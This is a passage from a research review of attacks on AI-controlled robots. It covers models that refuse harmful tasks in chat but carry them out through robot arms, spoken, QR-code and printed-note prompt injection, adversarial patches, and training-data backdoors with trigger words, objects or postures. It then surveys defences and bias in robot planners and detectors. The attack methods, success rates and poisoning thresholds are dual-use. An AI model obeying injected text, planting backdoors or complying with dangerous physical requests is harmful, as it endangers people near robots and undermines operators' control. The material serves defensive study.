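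Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, compared how seven recent models responded to the same five tasks in text and through a two-armed robot. One task was to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll. The other four were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium power bank in water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. The researchers used no trick wording.

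The models refused 73% of requests for instructions in text, but only 19% of simulated trials in which they used the robot's cameras and directed its grippers. On the physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 such trials. When three of those six controlled the joint angles directly, they refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest difference, refusing every request in text and none on the physical robot.

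Poor vision explains some of this, as two models described the doll as a bag. But in simulation, giving the models a list of the objects did not bring the refusals back. The models refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 samples when they were given that list and asked for a written plan, but never when they had the same list and control of the grippers. On the physical robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read both chemical labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials and went ahead in 18 of those. In the 174 burner trials where a model complied, none mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these dangers in text.

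Models can also be more cautious on a robot than in text. Both Claude models explained in text how to stab the doll every time, yet the four models other than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 70 of 78 doll trials on the physical robot. About half of the refusals made before the arm moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Sun and colleagues used one wording per task, and stabbing a doll injures nobody, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the drop. For an attacker, the drop means that a jailbreak may be unnecessary, because an ordinary request can be enough if the danger lies in the objects rather than the wording.

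### Instructions in sound and print

The Darknavy team used a spoken sentence to get root access to a Unitree G1. Injected speech or text can also change a robot's movements without giving the attacker access to its computer. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes how the BT6 team demonstrated this at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference and called it "kinetic prompt injection". The team used a Unitree Go2 with two of Google's robot models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and attacked only through the robot's standard camera and microphone.

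In one test, phrases spoken nearby entered the model's context and made the robot behave more aggressively. In another, the robot read a QR code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and its behaviour changed markedly. BT6 sorted the failures into three classes: the robot moves in ways that conflict with its task or safety requirements, it takes commands from the attacker's context instead of the operator, or it ignores, delays or reinterprets later orders. The last class is especially worrying because an operator who notices the problem may be unable to correct it with new orders.

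Antipov does not report the number of trials, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. The Go2 that Robey and colleagues tested used an OpenAI model, so the results with Gemini may not apply to the robot as Unitree sells it. BT6 also found a command for disabling obstacle avoidance, two years after Robey and colleagues used one on the same type of robot.

Controlled trials give a better estimate of how often printed text misleads a model. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed paper notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the scene and asked three models for a plan, but did not have the arm carry it out. In 1,800 trials per model, the notes redirected GPT-4o 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash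 29.4% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. A friendly note with no instruction never redirected any of the models.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels always failed, while notes presented as messages from an operator, a system or a safety authority succeeded in 57 to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. Spelling out the sorting rule in that command made both models easier to mislead, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace.

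In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This allows a simple breakdown:

P(success) ≈ P(mentions note) × P(obeys note | mentions it)

For GPT-4o, this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%. For Qwen, it is 0.242 × 0.207, or about 5%. Qwen mentioned notes somewhat less often, but the larger difference was that it usually disregarded the ones it mentioned. A developer who wants a robot to read signs without obeying all of them should therefore try to reduce the second factor.

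In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how signs affected AI models' commands to a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle parked in its path. The correct command was to stop. The researchers used photographs from the vehicle's camera under varied lighting and counted how often each model ordered the vehicle to proceed. GPT-4o did so in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the parked vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. For the smaller open model InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%, respectively. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the risk of a collision if the vehicle moved forward, but used the sign as evidence that it was safe.

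In a flight simulator, a drone that had always chosen a clear roof landed on one strewn with debris in 92% of runs after the researchers put a sign there. A search program had chosen the wording and colours of most of these signs by testing many combinations. In drone landings with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.75% when the program had also optimized the colours. Signs with poorly chosen words and optimized colours succeeded only 6.3% of the time.

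### Patterns that confuse the vision system

An adversarial pattern works on the numbers in an image. In its basic form, the attacker changes an image x into

x̂ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the change and ε keeps it small. A program looks for the δ that pushes the model's output furthest from the correct action, usually by calculating how the output depends on each pixel. A printed patch can be conspicuous, but it covers only part of the scene. Burbano and colleagues list similar attacks on vehicles from earlier research, including dirty-looking road markings that mislead lane detection and 3D-printed objects that fool a car's perception.

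*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared such attacks on three VLAs. In simulation, one patch method caused failure rates of 100% on OpenVLA, 55% on SpatialVLA and 25% on π₀-fast. Images designed to freeze the arm had average success rates of 95%, 73% and 60%, respectively. Li and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's weakness to its simple encoding of movements, which divides each one into 256 steps.

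They then printed a patch and placed it in front of a real Franka arm controlled by π₀-fast. The arm failed in 42.5% of 200 trials, and in one pictured case it crashed into a rubbish bin. However, they counted every failed task as a successful attack. In the same series of tests, a version of π₀-fast with a hidden trigger planted during training failed 40% of the time even when the trigger was absent. This is only a rough baseline because the two models are not identical. Still, the patch may have added very little to the arm's ordinary error rate.

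### Inside knowledge and simulation

Attacks that use adversarial patterns mostly need knowledge an outsider would not have, or work only in simulation. Calculating a pattern usually requires the model's weights, the effect is weaker on newer models, and the result on a real robot arm is ambiguous. A company that keeps its VLA private makes such an attack considerably harder, although attackers can still try patterns developed on a similar open model.

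The objection is weaker for attacks that use language. Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes in plain English and did not tune them to any model. Burbano and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can query the same model. Anyone can query a commercial model, and Robey and colleagues got the Go2's standing instructions by asking the robot for them. Sun and colleagues needed no inside knowledge.

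There are better reasons for caution about these results. None of the measured experiments used a humanoid, and most of the sign tests recorded only the model's answer, not what a moving robot would do over the next few seconds, when a closer view might correct the mistake. These tests also used older models than Sun and colleagues did, so the percentages may not hold for robots sold in late 2026.

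The choice of attack also depends on the attacker's access to the robot. Someone who holds the owner's phone can often steer the robot by remote control and has little need for a jailbreak. Jailbreaks matter more where a robot takes requests from people with limited permissions, such as customers in a shop or patients in a ward. A printed sign requires even less access. It can stay on a wall after the attacker has left, and every robot that passes may read it.

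### Defences and what they cost

A guardrail checks the planner's proposal before the robot acts. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built one called RoboGuard. Its designer first writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model then reads these rules together with the robot's current map and turns them into precise constraints. It never sees the user's request, so a clever request cannot persuade it directly. The constraints form one logical formula:

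φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan must satisfy every constraint. If the map shows a person in region 2 and the user has asked the robot to hit someone, one constraint might be never to enter region 2. A conventional program checks the plan step by step. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formula.

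The table compares RoboGuard with three defences that Samarakoon and colleagues tested against printed notes. The percentages for those three defences are for GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen, in that order.

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, simulated maps | 92.3% | 2.3% | All safe tasks completed |
| RoboGuard, real Jackal robot | 100% | 0% | All ten completed |
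| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 27.0%, 29.4%, 5.0% | 6.7%, 0.3%, 0% | No loss in sorting |
| Asking the model again whether the plan fits the command | 27.0%, 29.4%, 5.0% | 4.1%, 2.9%, 0% | No loss in sorting |
| Covering all text in the image | 27.0%, 29.4%, 5.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | No loss in sorting |

RoboGuard also stopped all but 5.2% of attacks when the attacker could see its internal state. *RoboSafe* (2025), a similar system that bases its checks on what the robot observes and has done, reduced the average rate of harmful actions under a jailbreak to 5.22%.

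Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the formula, but the formula itself can be incomplete. It sometimes didn't account for the fact that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, since a person missing from the map gets no protection. How often it blocks legitimate tasks is also uncertain. Even if it blocked none of ten on the real robot, the true rate could be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence.

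The defences against notes separate trusted commands from text the robot observes, and covering the text does this most completely. However, the sorting task did not require reading. A hospital robot that cannot read medicine labels, or a warehouse robot that cannot read shelf numbers, would be unable to do part of its job. A robot that ignored every written instruction would also ignore a genuine warning about a wet floor. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA a protective instruction to counter hidden triggers, and the instruction stopped every legitimate task as well as every attack.

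Comparing readings from several sensors could catch some of a language model's mistakes. In the vehicle test, a distance sensor would have detected the parked vehicle regardless of the text on the sign. None of these studies measured how much such comparisons help. They would not help against a note that makes a robot put fruit in the wrong basket, because the sensor readings would still match. Researchers have also fed false readings to laser sensors. A robot that stops whenever its sensor readings conflict may abandon legitimate tasks in rain or near glass.

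The last defence is a limit on speed, force or distance to obstacles that no model can change. The language model could switch off the Go2's obstacle avoidance, so that was not such a limit. The Jackal's planner had no control over the sensors or motor controller, yet RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials, because a robot can block an exit or spy on someone without breaking any motion limit. Fixed limits can prevent a violent collision even when the planner has accepted a harmful request. They need not make the robot refuse any requests, but they slow it down around people on every errand.

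## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who cannot access a robot's computer or send instructions to its planner may still be able to tamper with its training data. Deliberately inserting harmful examples into that data is called data poisoning. It can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the trained model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, an object on the table or the position of the robot's arm.

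Demonstrations are slow and expensive to record, so many developers share them or start from a model that someone else trained. SmolVLA, for example, was trained on community recordings. A company that downloads such a model can test how it behaves but usually can't check every recording used to train it.

### From altered episodes to hidden behaviour

A VLA learns by imitation. For each moment of an episode, training adjusts the network so that it becomes more likely to produce the operator's movement when it receives the same images and instruction. In a poisoned episode, the attacker has added the trigger to the images or the instruction and replaced the operator's movement with a different one. Training then fits the network to both kinds of episode at once. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues write this as a single objective with two terms:

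min over θ of { −E_c[log f_θ(a_c | x_c)] − E_b[log f_θ(a_b | x_b)] }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the clean term, on the left, x_c is an ordinary input (an image and an instruction), a_c is the movement recorded with it, and f_θ(a_c | x_c) is the probability that the network gives to that movement. The logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, so the minus sign makes the term large when the network gives the recorded movement a low probability. E_c averages over all the clean examples. The backdoor term, on the right, does the same for the poisoned examples, where x_b contains the trigger and a_b is the attacker's movement. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of the two terms as small as possible.

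The network can fit both terms because the trigger separates the two kinds of input. Ordinary tests measure only how well the model handles clean inputs, so a backdoored model can pass them. Someone testing whether a robot can put a brick in a box has no reason to add a made-up word to the command.

With N clean and M poisoned episodes, the poisoning rate is

α = M / (N + M)

A low rate helps the attacker in two ways. There is less to plant, and there is less for a reviewer to find.

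### Three episodes among 320

In July 2026, Bühler and Schutera reported how low that rate can be for a simple attack. They trained SmolVLA to control a low-cost SO-101 arm that picks up a blue Lego brick and places it on a black square. An operator recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. The researchers used 320 for training and 80 to check how closely the model's movements matched the operator's. The poisoned episodes needed no new recordings, because each reused a clean episode with a still image, a made-up word in the instruction and one fixed joint position in place of the movement.

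They trained one model on the clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added and one with three. Each model then attempted the task 120 times on the real arm, 30 with an ordinary command and 90 with the trigger word at the front, middle or end of the command. A trial succeeded if the brick reached the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success with an ordinary command | Success with the trigger word |
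|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% (25 of 90) |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% (6 of 90) |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% (0 of 90) |

The word disturbed even the model trained without poisoned episodes, presumably because it made the command unfamiliar. The effect of one poisoned episode should therefore be measured by the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, not the drop from 50%. That gap is too large to be due to chance in the trials, but Bühler and Schutera trained only one model on each dataset, so some of it could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

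The model trained with one poisoned episode still moved the arm much as the operator had but rarely finished the task. The model trained with three moved the arm to the attacker's position and kept it there. This happened wherever the trigger word appeared in the command, although the poisoned episodes had it only at the start.

It is uncertain how many episodes an attacker would need in a larger dataset. The community collection for LeRobot, an open robotics library, held 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes. Bühler and Schutera apply the rate from their experiment:

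3 / (320 + 3) ≈ 0.93%, or roughly 1%

22,900 × 1% ≈ 230 episodes

They call it an open question whether 230 poisoned episodes would be enough. The calculation assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of episodes that are poisoned. They also cite research in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to poison language models of very different sizes, which suggests that the absolute number may matter more. If so, an attacker might need far fewer than 230.

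There are also reasons to think 230 might be too few. The experiment used one task and one robot, and introduced the poisoned data in the last round of training. In a community collection, poisoned data would be mixed with recordings of many tasks and robots. A company would usually then train the model further on its own clean data, which might weaken the backdoor.

### Trigger words in a task planner

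An attacker can also put a backdoor in a robot's planner. Many robots send their requests to a large language model on a central server. To adapt that model to a kitchen or a hospital without retraining it, a developer can tune a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers sent to the model with every request. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; accepted by the robotics conference IROS for 2026) describes an attack that hides a backdoor in the soft prompt and leaves the large model unchanged. The attacker must supply the tuning data or control the tuning, and later get a trigger word into a request, but needs no access to the robot's hardware or the central model.

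Researchers tuned seven open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 household examples. For each of two triggers, they poisoned 10% of the data. When a request contained a trigger, the models scored between 97.3% and 100% for producing the attacker's plan, which was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. The score counts each step separately, so a plan that stopped after grabbing the knife would score two-thirds. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the harmful steps.

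Multiple triggers make the backdoor harder to remove, because the others still work after a defender finds one. Different triggers can also have different results. One model responded to one trigger with the knife plan and to another with a plan to put a cat on the stove and turn the stove on.

Al Nahian and colleagues selected their triggers with an optimization program because arbitrary words worked less well. The least effective of ten arbitrary triggers set off the attack 86.7% of the time, and other odd words that were not triggers set it off up to 71.6% of the time. With ten optimized triggers, these figures were 97.5% and 2.5%. A developer who adds nonsense words to test requests might therefore expose a backdoor with arbitrary triggers, but would probably miss one with optimized triggers.

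There is less evidence about what happens when a robot carries out such plans. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, the researchers ran only plans from requests without a trigger. Five clean planners completed between 37.4% and 68.8% of the tasks on average, and their backdoored versions completed between 44.5% and 70.7%. In the simulation, the backdoor therefore left normal work intact on average, although the rates for individual tasks sometimes rose or fell by more than 30 percentage points.

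The physical test was a single demonstration with a robot arm on a wheeled base. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the robot followed a plan to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. Al Nahian and colleagues give no success rate for the test.

### Redirecting a whole movement

Making an arm complete a different task is harder than making it fail, because the attacker's movement has to succeed at grasping, lifting and placing. Huang, Chen and colleagues did this with 1% poisoned data in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026). Whenever a certain object was in the scene, the arm was supposed to pick it up and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction. In simulations with four VLAs, the arm completed this task in 78.2% of trials on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack at the same poisoning rate. Success on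 normal tasks was only 3.8 percentage points below the published results for clean models.

This attacker has far more control than a volunteer who uploads a few bad recordings. The attacker can add data, inspect the model, design the trigger object to suit it, and decide how training handles clean and poisoned episodes. Huang and colleagues tested how much the tailored object and the special training each contributed in one group of simulated tasks. The full attack succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% with the tailored object but more conventional training, and 20.4% with the special training but an ordinary object.

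The object therefore mattered most. An attacker needs a copy of the model to design the object, and anyone can download an open model. This suggests that an attacker could do serious damage with less control over training than the full method requires, although Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who only contributes data.

The physical test used 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones for each of four tasks. With a blue cup in the scene, a small arm put the cup on the plate in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed its instructed task in 72. It also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the backdoor did not cause all of those 72 failures. Putting a cup on a plate is harmless, but using a cup as the trigger creates a safety risk because one can turn up by chance and might then set off the backdoor with no attacker present.

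### Words, objects and postures

The number of episodes an attacker needs depends heavily on the goal. Li and colleagues compared three goals in simulation, with 4% of the data poisoned. Backdoors that only had to make the task fail worked in nearly all trials, and those that made the gripper open worked in roughly 90%. A backdoor that had to produce a chosen series of movements worked in 58.4%. On a real Franka arm, the gripper attack's success rate fell to 20%, while the attack that produced a chosen series of movements still worked in 50% of trials.

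For that chosen series, a word alone worked better as a trigger than an object alone (66.7% compared with 46.2%), and combining them worked no better than the word alone. The method also needed enough poisoned data. With the OpenVLA model, it succeeded about 75% of the time at a poisoning rate of 4%, but only 10.6% of the time when Huang and colleagues adapted it to their own tasks at a rate of 1%. A handful of bad episodes can therefore be enough to stop a robot, but making it perform actions the attacker has chosen takes more poisoned data or a stronger attacker.

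A trigger need not be visible or audible. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm's starting posture as the trigger. They poisoned 10% of the recordings for each of five tasks, pairing a slightly unusual posture with the reverse of the operator's movements. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model or control its training, but someone has to put the arm in that posture later. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician could do this. On a real SO-101 arm, five models failed 89.5% to 98.3% of the time from the trigger posture, compared with about 3% to 21% from a normal one.

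Their simulations are less convincing in places. On long tasks, the attack success rate for two of the models was lower than their ordinary failure rate, so there is no sign that the trigger had any effect. The method's main advantage is that it leaves nothing in the camera images for defences to detect. Even when Guo and colleagues compressed the images to half quality, the attack succeeded 86% of the time.

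| Study | Attacker's access to training | Trigger | Poisoned data | Result on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Data only | Made-up word | 0.9% | Task failed in all 90 trials |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Tuning data or the tuning process | Made-up word | 10% for each trigger | One demonstration |
| Li and colleagues | Data | Word and object together | 4% | Chosen task completed in 50% of trials |
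| Guo and colleagues | Data only | Starting posture | 10% | Task failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials |
| Huang and colleagues | Data, model and training process | Object | 1% | Chosen task completed in 46 of 80 trials |

All these attackers need access to the training data and later to the robot or its surroundings, where they present the trigger. The researchers poisoned the data themselves, and none of the studies reports a poisoned robot dataset in use. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because none of the studies describes searching public datasets for poison, and a backdoor that ordinary tests miss could go unnoticed for a long time.

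### Catching a backdoor while the robot runs

Simple filters provide little protection against hidden triggers. When Li and colleagues used a language model to screen instructions for trigger words, their attack's success rate on OpenVLA fell only from 75.4% to 54.7%. Adding noise to the camera images did not reduce it.

Newer defences monitor the network's internal signals. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns what these signals look like in trigger-free runs. It checks how the network encodes each input and how the signals change from one layer to the next, and raises an alarm if either departs too far from normal. Its developers tested it in simulation on tasks that it had not seen during its own training:

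| Attack | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| A white patch makes the task fail | 100% | 0.57% |
| A physical object redirects the robot to another goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| A word and a red dot together open the gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

A run counts as detected if the alarm sounds at any point, so these rates may include runs where the alarm came too late to stop the robot from dropping a knife. Setting up the layer check also requires a triggered run that the detector has already caught on a familiar task. In the middle row, the robot would interrupt about one normal run in twelve.

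*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that is meant to keep the robot working instead of stopping it. The program searches for a small part of the camera image whose removal returns the network's signals to normal. It then fills that part in to match the surroundings before the robot chooses its next movement. Against one attack in simulation, this cut the attack's average success rate from 100% to 7.0%, with little effect on normal tasks. Image compression and added noise left the rate at 100%. The method works only for compact visual triggers, which in these tests covered at most about 6% of the image. It does not protect against triggers such as a spoken word or a starting posture, and Fu and colleagues do not promise that the robot will recover if an attacker knows the defence and designs around it.

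*When Attention Betrays* (2026) takes a similar approach, masking and reconstructing suspicious parts of the image without retraining the VLA. Its tests included two humanoid robots and an industrial arm, while most other backdoor experiments have used only arms. The backdoors moved the robots into positions where they might collide with something.

If the backdoor is in the planner, a defender can check the plans it produces. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to judge each plan before the robot acts. Because it examines the plan rather than the training data, it can catch a harmful step whether it came from a backdoor, a jailbreak or an ordinary mistake. To test it, the researchers wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into household plans, often scattering the steps among harmless ones. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a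 cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, so the judge must take the first step into account to recognise that the last is harmful.

The simplest version of the judge read the whole plan at once. With each of six language models, at least 90% of its alarms were correct, a measure called precision. The share of harmful plans it caught, called recall, varied much more, from 50.7% to 95.5%. The full version ignores irrelevant objects, goes through the plan step by step and keeps a record of what has changed. This helped the three models with the lowest recall but made the other three overcautious:

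| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

With Grok-3-mini, nearly a third of the step-by-step alarms were false. The judges wrongly flagged actions such as walking towards a rubbish bin or switching on a second light. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, so current ones may do better. Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves rather than taking them from a backdoored planner, which might conceal such steps differently. PROTEA also needs a plan in words or symbols, so it could not check a robot like Figure's, where the slow model passes only a vector to the fast one.

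### Provenance, auditing and retraining

Provenance is the record of where an episode came from, including who made it, on which robot, and who has changed it since. Bühler and Schutera want open-source projects to treat provenance as a major concern. They also recommend auditing datasets and automatically searching for unusual movements, but they tested none of these measures. A signed provenance record would let a developer remove everything from a contributor who turned out to be malicious. It would not show that an episode is sound or reveal accidental errors and gaps, and an attacker could steal a trusted contributor's account.

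How well an audit detects poisoned data depends on how the data was altered. Bühler and Schutera's altered episodes show a still image for 15 seconds with a single repeated joint position, so a short program could find them. Huang and colleagues' altered episodes are much harder to spot because they show an arm competently putting a cup on a plate, and only the instruction is wrong. A reviewer might notice the mismatch by comparing the instruction with the video, but few people would do that for 20,000 episodes.

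Automatic labelling of the kind Figure used for Helix might help, because it would replace the mismatched instruction with one that fits the movement, and would also remove a trigger word. None of these studies tested this, and it would not remove a posture trigger.

Guo and colleagues propose tracing data with a posture trigger. A dataset's owner plants a harmless response to a secret posture, then checks whether someone else's robot produces that response. In their tests, the method identified the correct posture on the first guess 97.3% of the time. However, such a watermark is itself a backdoor, and anyone who learns the posture can trigger it.

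Deleting poisoned episodes does not change a model that has already learned from them. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove what the model learned, either. After 5,000 more training steps, the attack by Huang and colleagues still succeeded 73.4% of the time, down from 86.4%, while success on normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. Fu and colleagues also examined INFUSE, a backdoor designed to survive this kind of retraining.

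*TMT* describes a more targeted repair, which trains a copy of the model to move the same way when the trigger is present as the original does when it is absent. In simulation, this restored task success with the trigger present to between 92.2% and 95.5%. But the repair requires paired observations of the same scenes with and without the trigger, so the developer must already know what the trigger is. A developer who does not know can retrain an earlier model on clean data, but needs provenance records to identify which earlier model to use and which training episodes are clean.

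## Biased, missing and unrepresentative training data

A robot can learn harmful behaviour without an attacker. Its training data may include prejudice from the web, leave out some people or situations, contain mistakes, or come from a simulator that differs from the real world. Poisoned data typically causes harm when a trigger is present, but these faults can appear in ordinary use, whenever the robot meets a person or scene that its data covers poorly.

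### Stereotypes in a robot arm and a planner

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a published method for controlling a robot arm. The method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions from the internet. CLIP turns a command such as "pack the yellow block in the brown box" into a vector that helps the control network decide where to grasp. If CLIP has learned to associate a word with a type of face, that association can therefore change where the gripper goes.

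In a simulator, the researchers placed two blocks in front of the arm, each covered with a passport-style photo. The photos came from a set of 597 people who had stated their own race and sex. Across 1.3 million trials, the researchers gave the arm 62 different commands. Many of these, such as packing "the doctor block", required information that a face doesn't show. The arm packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. It chose Black men about 10% more often when the command named a "criminal block" than when it named a "person block". The word "janitor" had a similar effect for Latino men, and "doctor" made the arm less likely to choose women.

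Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. With 1.3 million trials, even small differences are significant. Some of the overall gap might also come from visual features of the photos, such as contrast. The changes in results between commands are stronger evidence of stereotyping because only the noun differed.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, extended this work to language models that plan a robot's actions. The researchers used a common method in which the planner selects the most probable option from a fixed list:

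l* = argmax over l in L of p(l | i)

Here i is a text describing the situation, L is the list of options, and p(l | i) is the probability that the model continues the text with option l. One text gave the robot three options, standing close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and then named the kind of person. Changing only the kind of person shows how much it affects the decision.

The study used 16 such texts, covering the robot's facial expression, its distance from people, its trust in a fellow worker, expected room cleanliness, security risk, rescue priority, and whom to ask for help or serve first. The researchers varied gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age in the descriptions, and deliberately included some offensive terms. They tested GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B.

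| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a fellow worker | Low for blind, paralysed, "mute" and "gypsy" people | Low for Black and nonspeaking people, among others |
| Facial expression | Sadness for blind and paralysed people and amputees | Disgust for Muslim, Jewish, Christian and Iraqi people; fear for Arab people |
| Security risk | Rarely high; about 50% probability for Iraqi people | High for Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others |
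| Whom to ask to carry a heavy box | Almost always a non-disabled person | More often a disabled person |
| Rescue priority | Low for white and able-bodied people, among others | Low for white and able-bodied people, among others |

The models did not always favour the same groups. Azeem and colleagues consider the rescue results mostly positive because disasters often hit marginalized groups harder. Small changes in wording also affected the models' output. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but not a Romani person's, although the words refer to the same people.

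A low trust rating could affect safety. In the manufacturing research behind that task, the robot's trust in a worker determines how much weight it gives the worker's commands. If a robot's software worked this way and included GPT-3.5's association, the robot might give less weight to a blind worker's order to stop.

### Harmful requests and newer models

Azeem and colleagues also asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate 31 harmful robot tasks. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, rated 10 of them acceptable, compared with eight for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and one for Microsoft's Copilot. All four accepted taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, away from its user. They all rejected "sexual predation" when the request named it, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

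Some of the tasks were impossible to do properly, such as separating criminals from other people entering a building, but three of the four chatbots rated that one as feasible. The researchers call a model unsafe for general use on a robot if it fails on even one task, much as an aircraft is grounded if a critical part fails. All four failed by this standard. The exact counts are less reliable because each chatbot rated each task only once under each set of instructions. The chatbots made errors on about a fifth of all tasks when they judged difficulty alone, and on about an eighth when they also had to judge acceptability.

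In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as refusing water to a patient because the patient spoke a foreign language. Across all nine categories of instruction, the models' responses broke a principle of medical ethics 54.4% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Newer models tended to have lower rates, but extra training on medical text gave no reliable benefit.

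This test measures whether a model follows someone else's discriminatory order, so it does not replicate the experiment in which the model itself chose whom to trust. There is only indirect evidence about how models make that choice. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found gender bias in newer language models, though less than in older ones. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites research that found bias in the actions of AI agents whose stated views showed little. A developer who tests only a planner's stated views could therefore miss bias in its decisions.

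### From a biased answer to a harmed person

Azeem and colleagues used no robots in their study; they supplied personal information themselves and recorded text and probabilities. When the study appeared in a journal, however, Lindahl (2025) announced at Carnegie Mellon University that researchers had evaluated how robots behave when they have personal information.

For such an answer to harm someone, several things have to happen:

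P(harm) = P(K) × P(B | K) × P(M | K, B) × P(H | K, B, M)

K means that the planner learns the person's characteristic, B that it makes a worse decision because of that characteristic, M that the robot carries out this decision, and H that the person is harmed as a result. The study estimates only the second factor, and only for two old models.

The first factor depends on the robot's design. A robot may learn a person's nationality in conversation or guess it from a camera image, and some researchers deliberately adapt a robot's behaviour to the user's supposed culture. A developer can reduce this factor by keeping such information out of decisions that don't need it. The third factor is plausible because Sun and colleagues showed that current models' unsafe plans become movements of a physical arm. Hundt and colleagues observed biased choices becoming movements, but only in a simulator.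 None of these studies documents a robot in use harming someone because of a stereotype.

The final factor also depends on what counts as harm. A hotel robot that always serves a disabled guest last discriminates without injuring anyone. Fewer things have to go wrong to cause this kind of harm than to cause an injury, and it is less likely to appear in an accident report.

### People whom detectors miss

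A robot that slows down near people must first detect them. If its person detector misses a child, the planner may treat the space where the child is standing as empty. Researchers measure this with the miss rate:

MR = FN / (TP + FN)

FN is the number of people the detector missed, and TP is the number it found. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated this rate for eight detectors on 8,311 street images taken from vehicles. The table gives the average for all eight and the figures for Faster R-CNN, one of the more accurate detectors.

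| Groups compared | Average miss rates | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 23.8% and 43.9% | 5.2% and 26.1% |
| Adults and children at night | 37.7% and 63.2% | 7.3% and 33.8% |
| Men and women | 20.3% and 21.5% | 3.8% and 4.1% |
| Men and women at night | 33.2% and 36.6% | 4.4% and 6.1% |
| Lighter and darker skin | 30.2% and 29.7% | 5.9% and 3.3% |

The gap in detection between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset, even though the images contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. The better detector missed fewer people overall but still missed children five times as often as adults.

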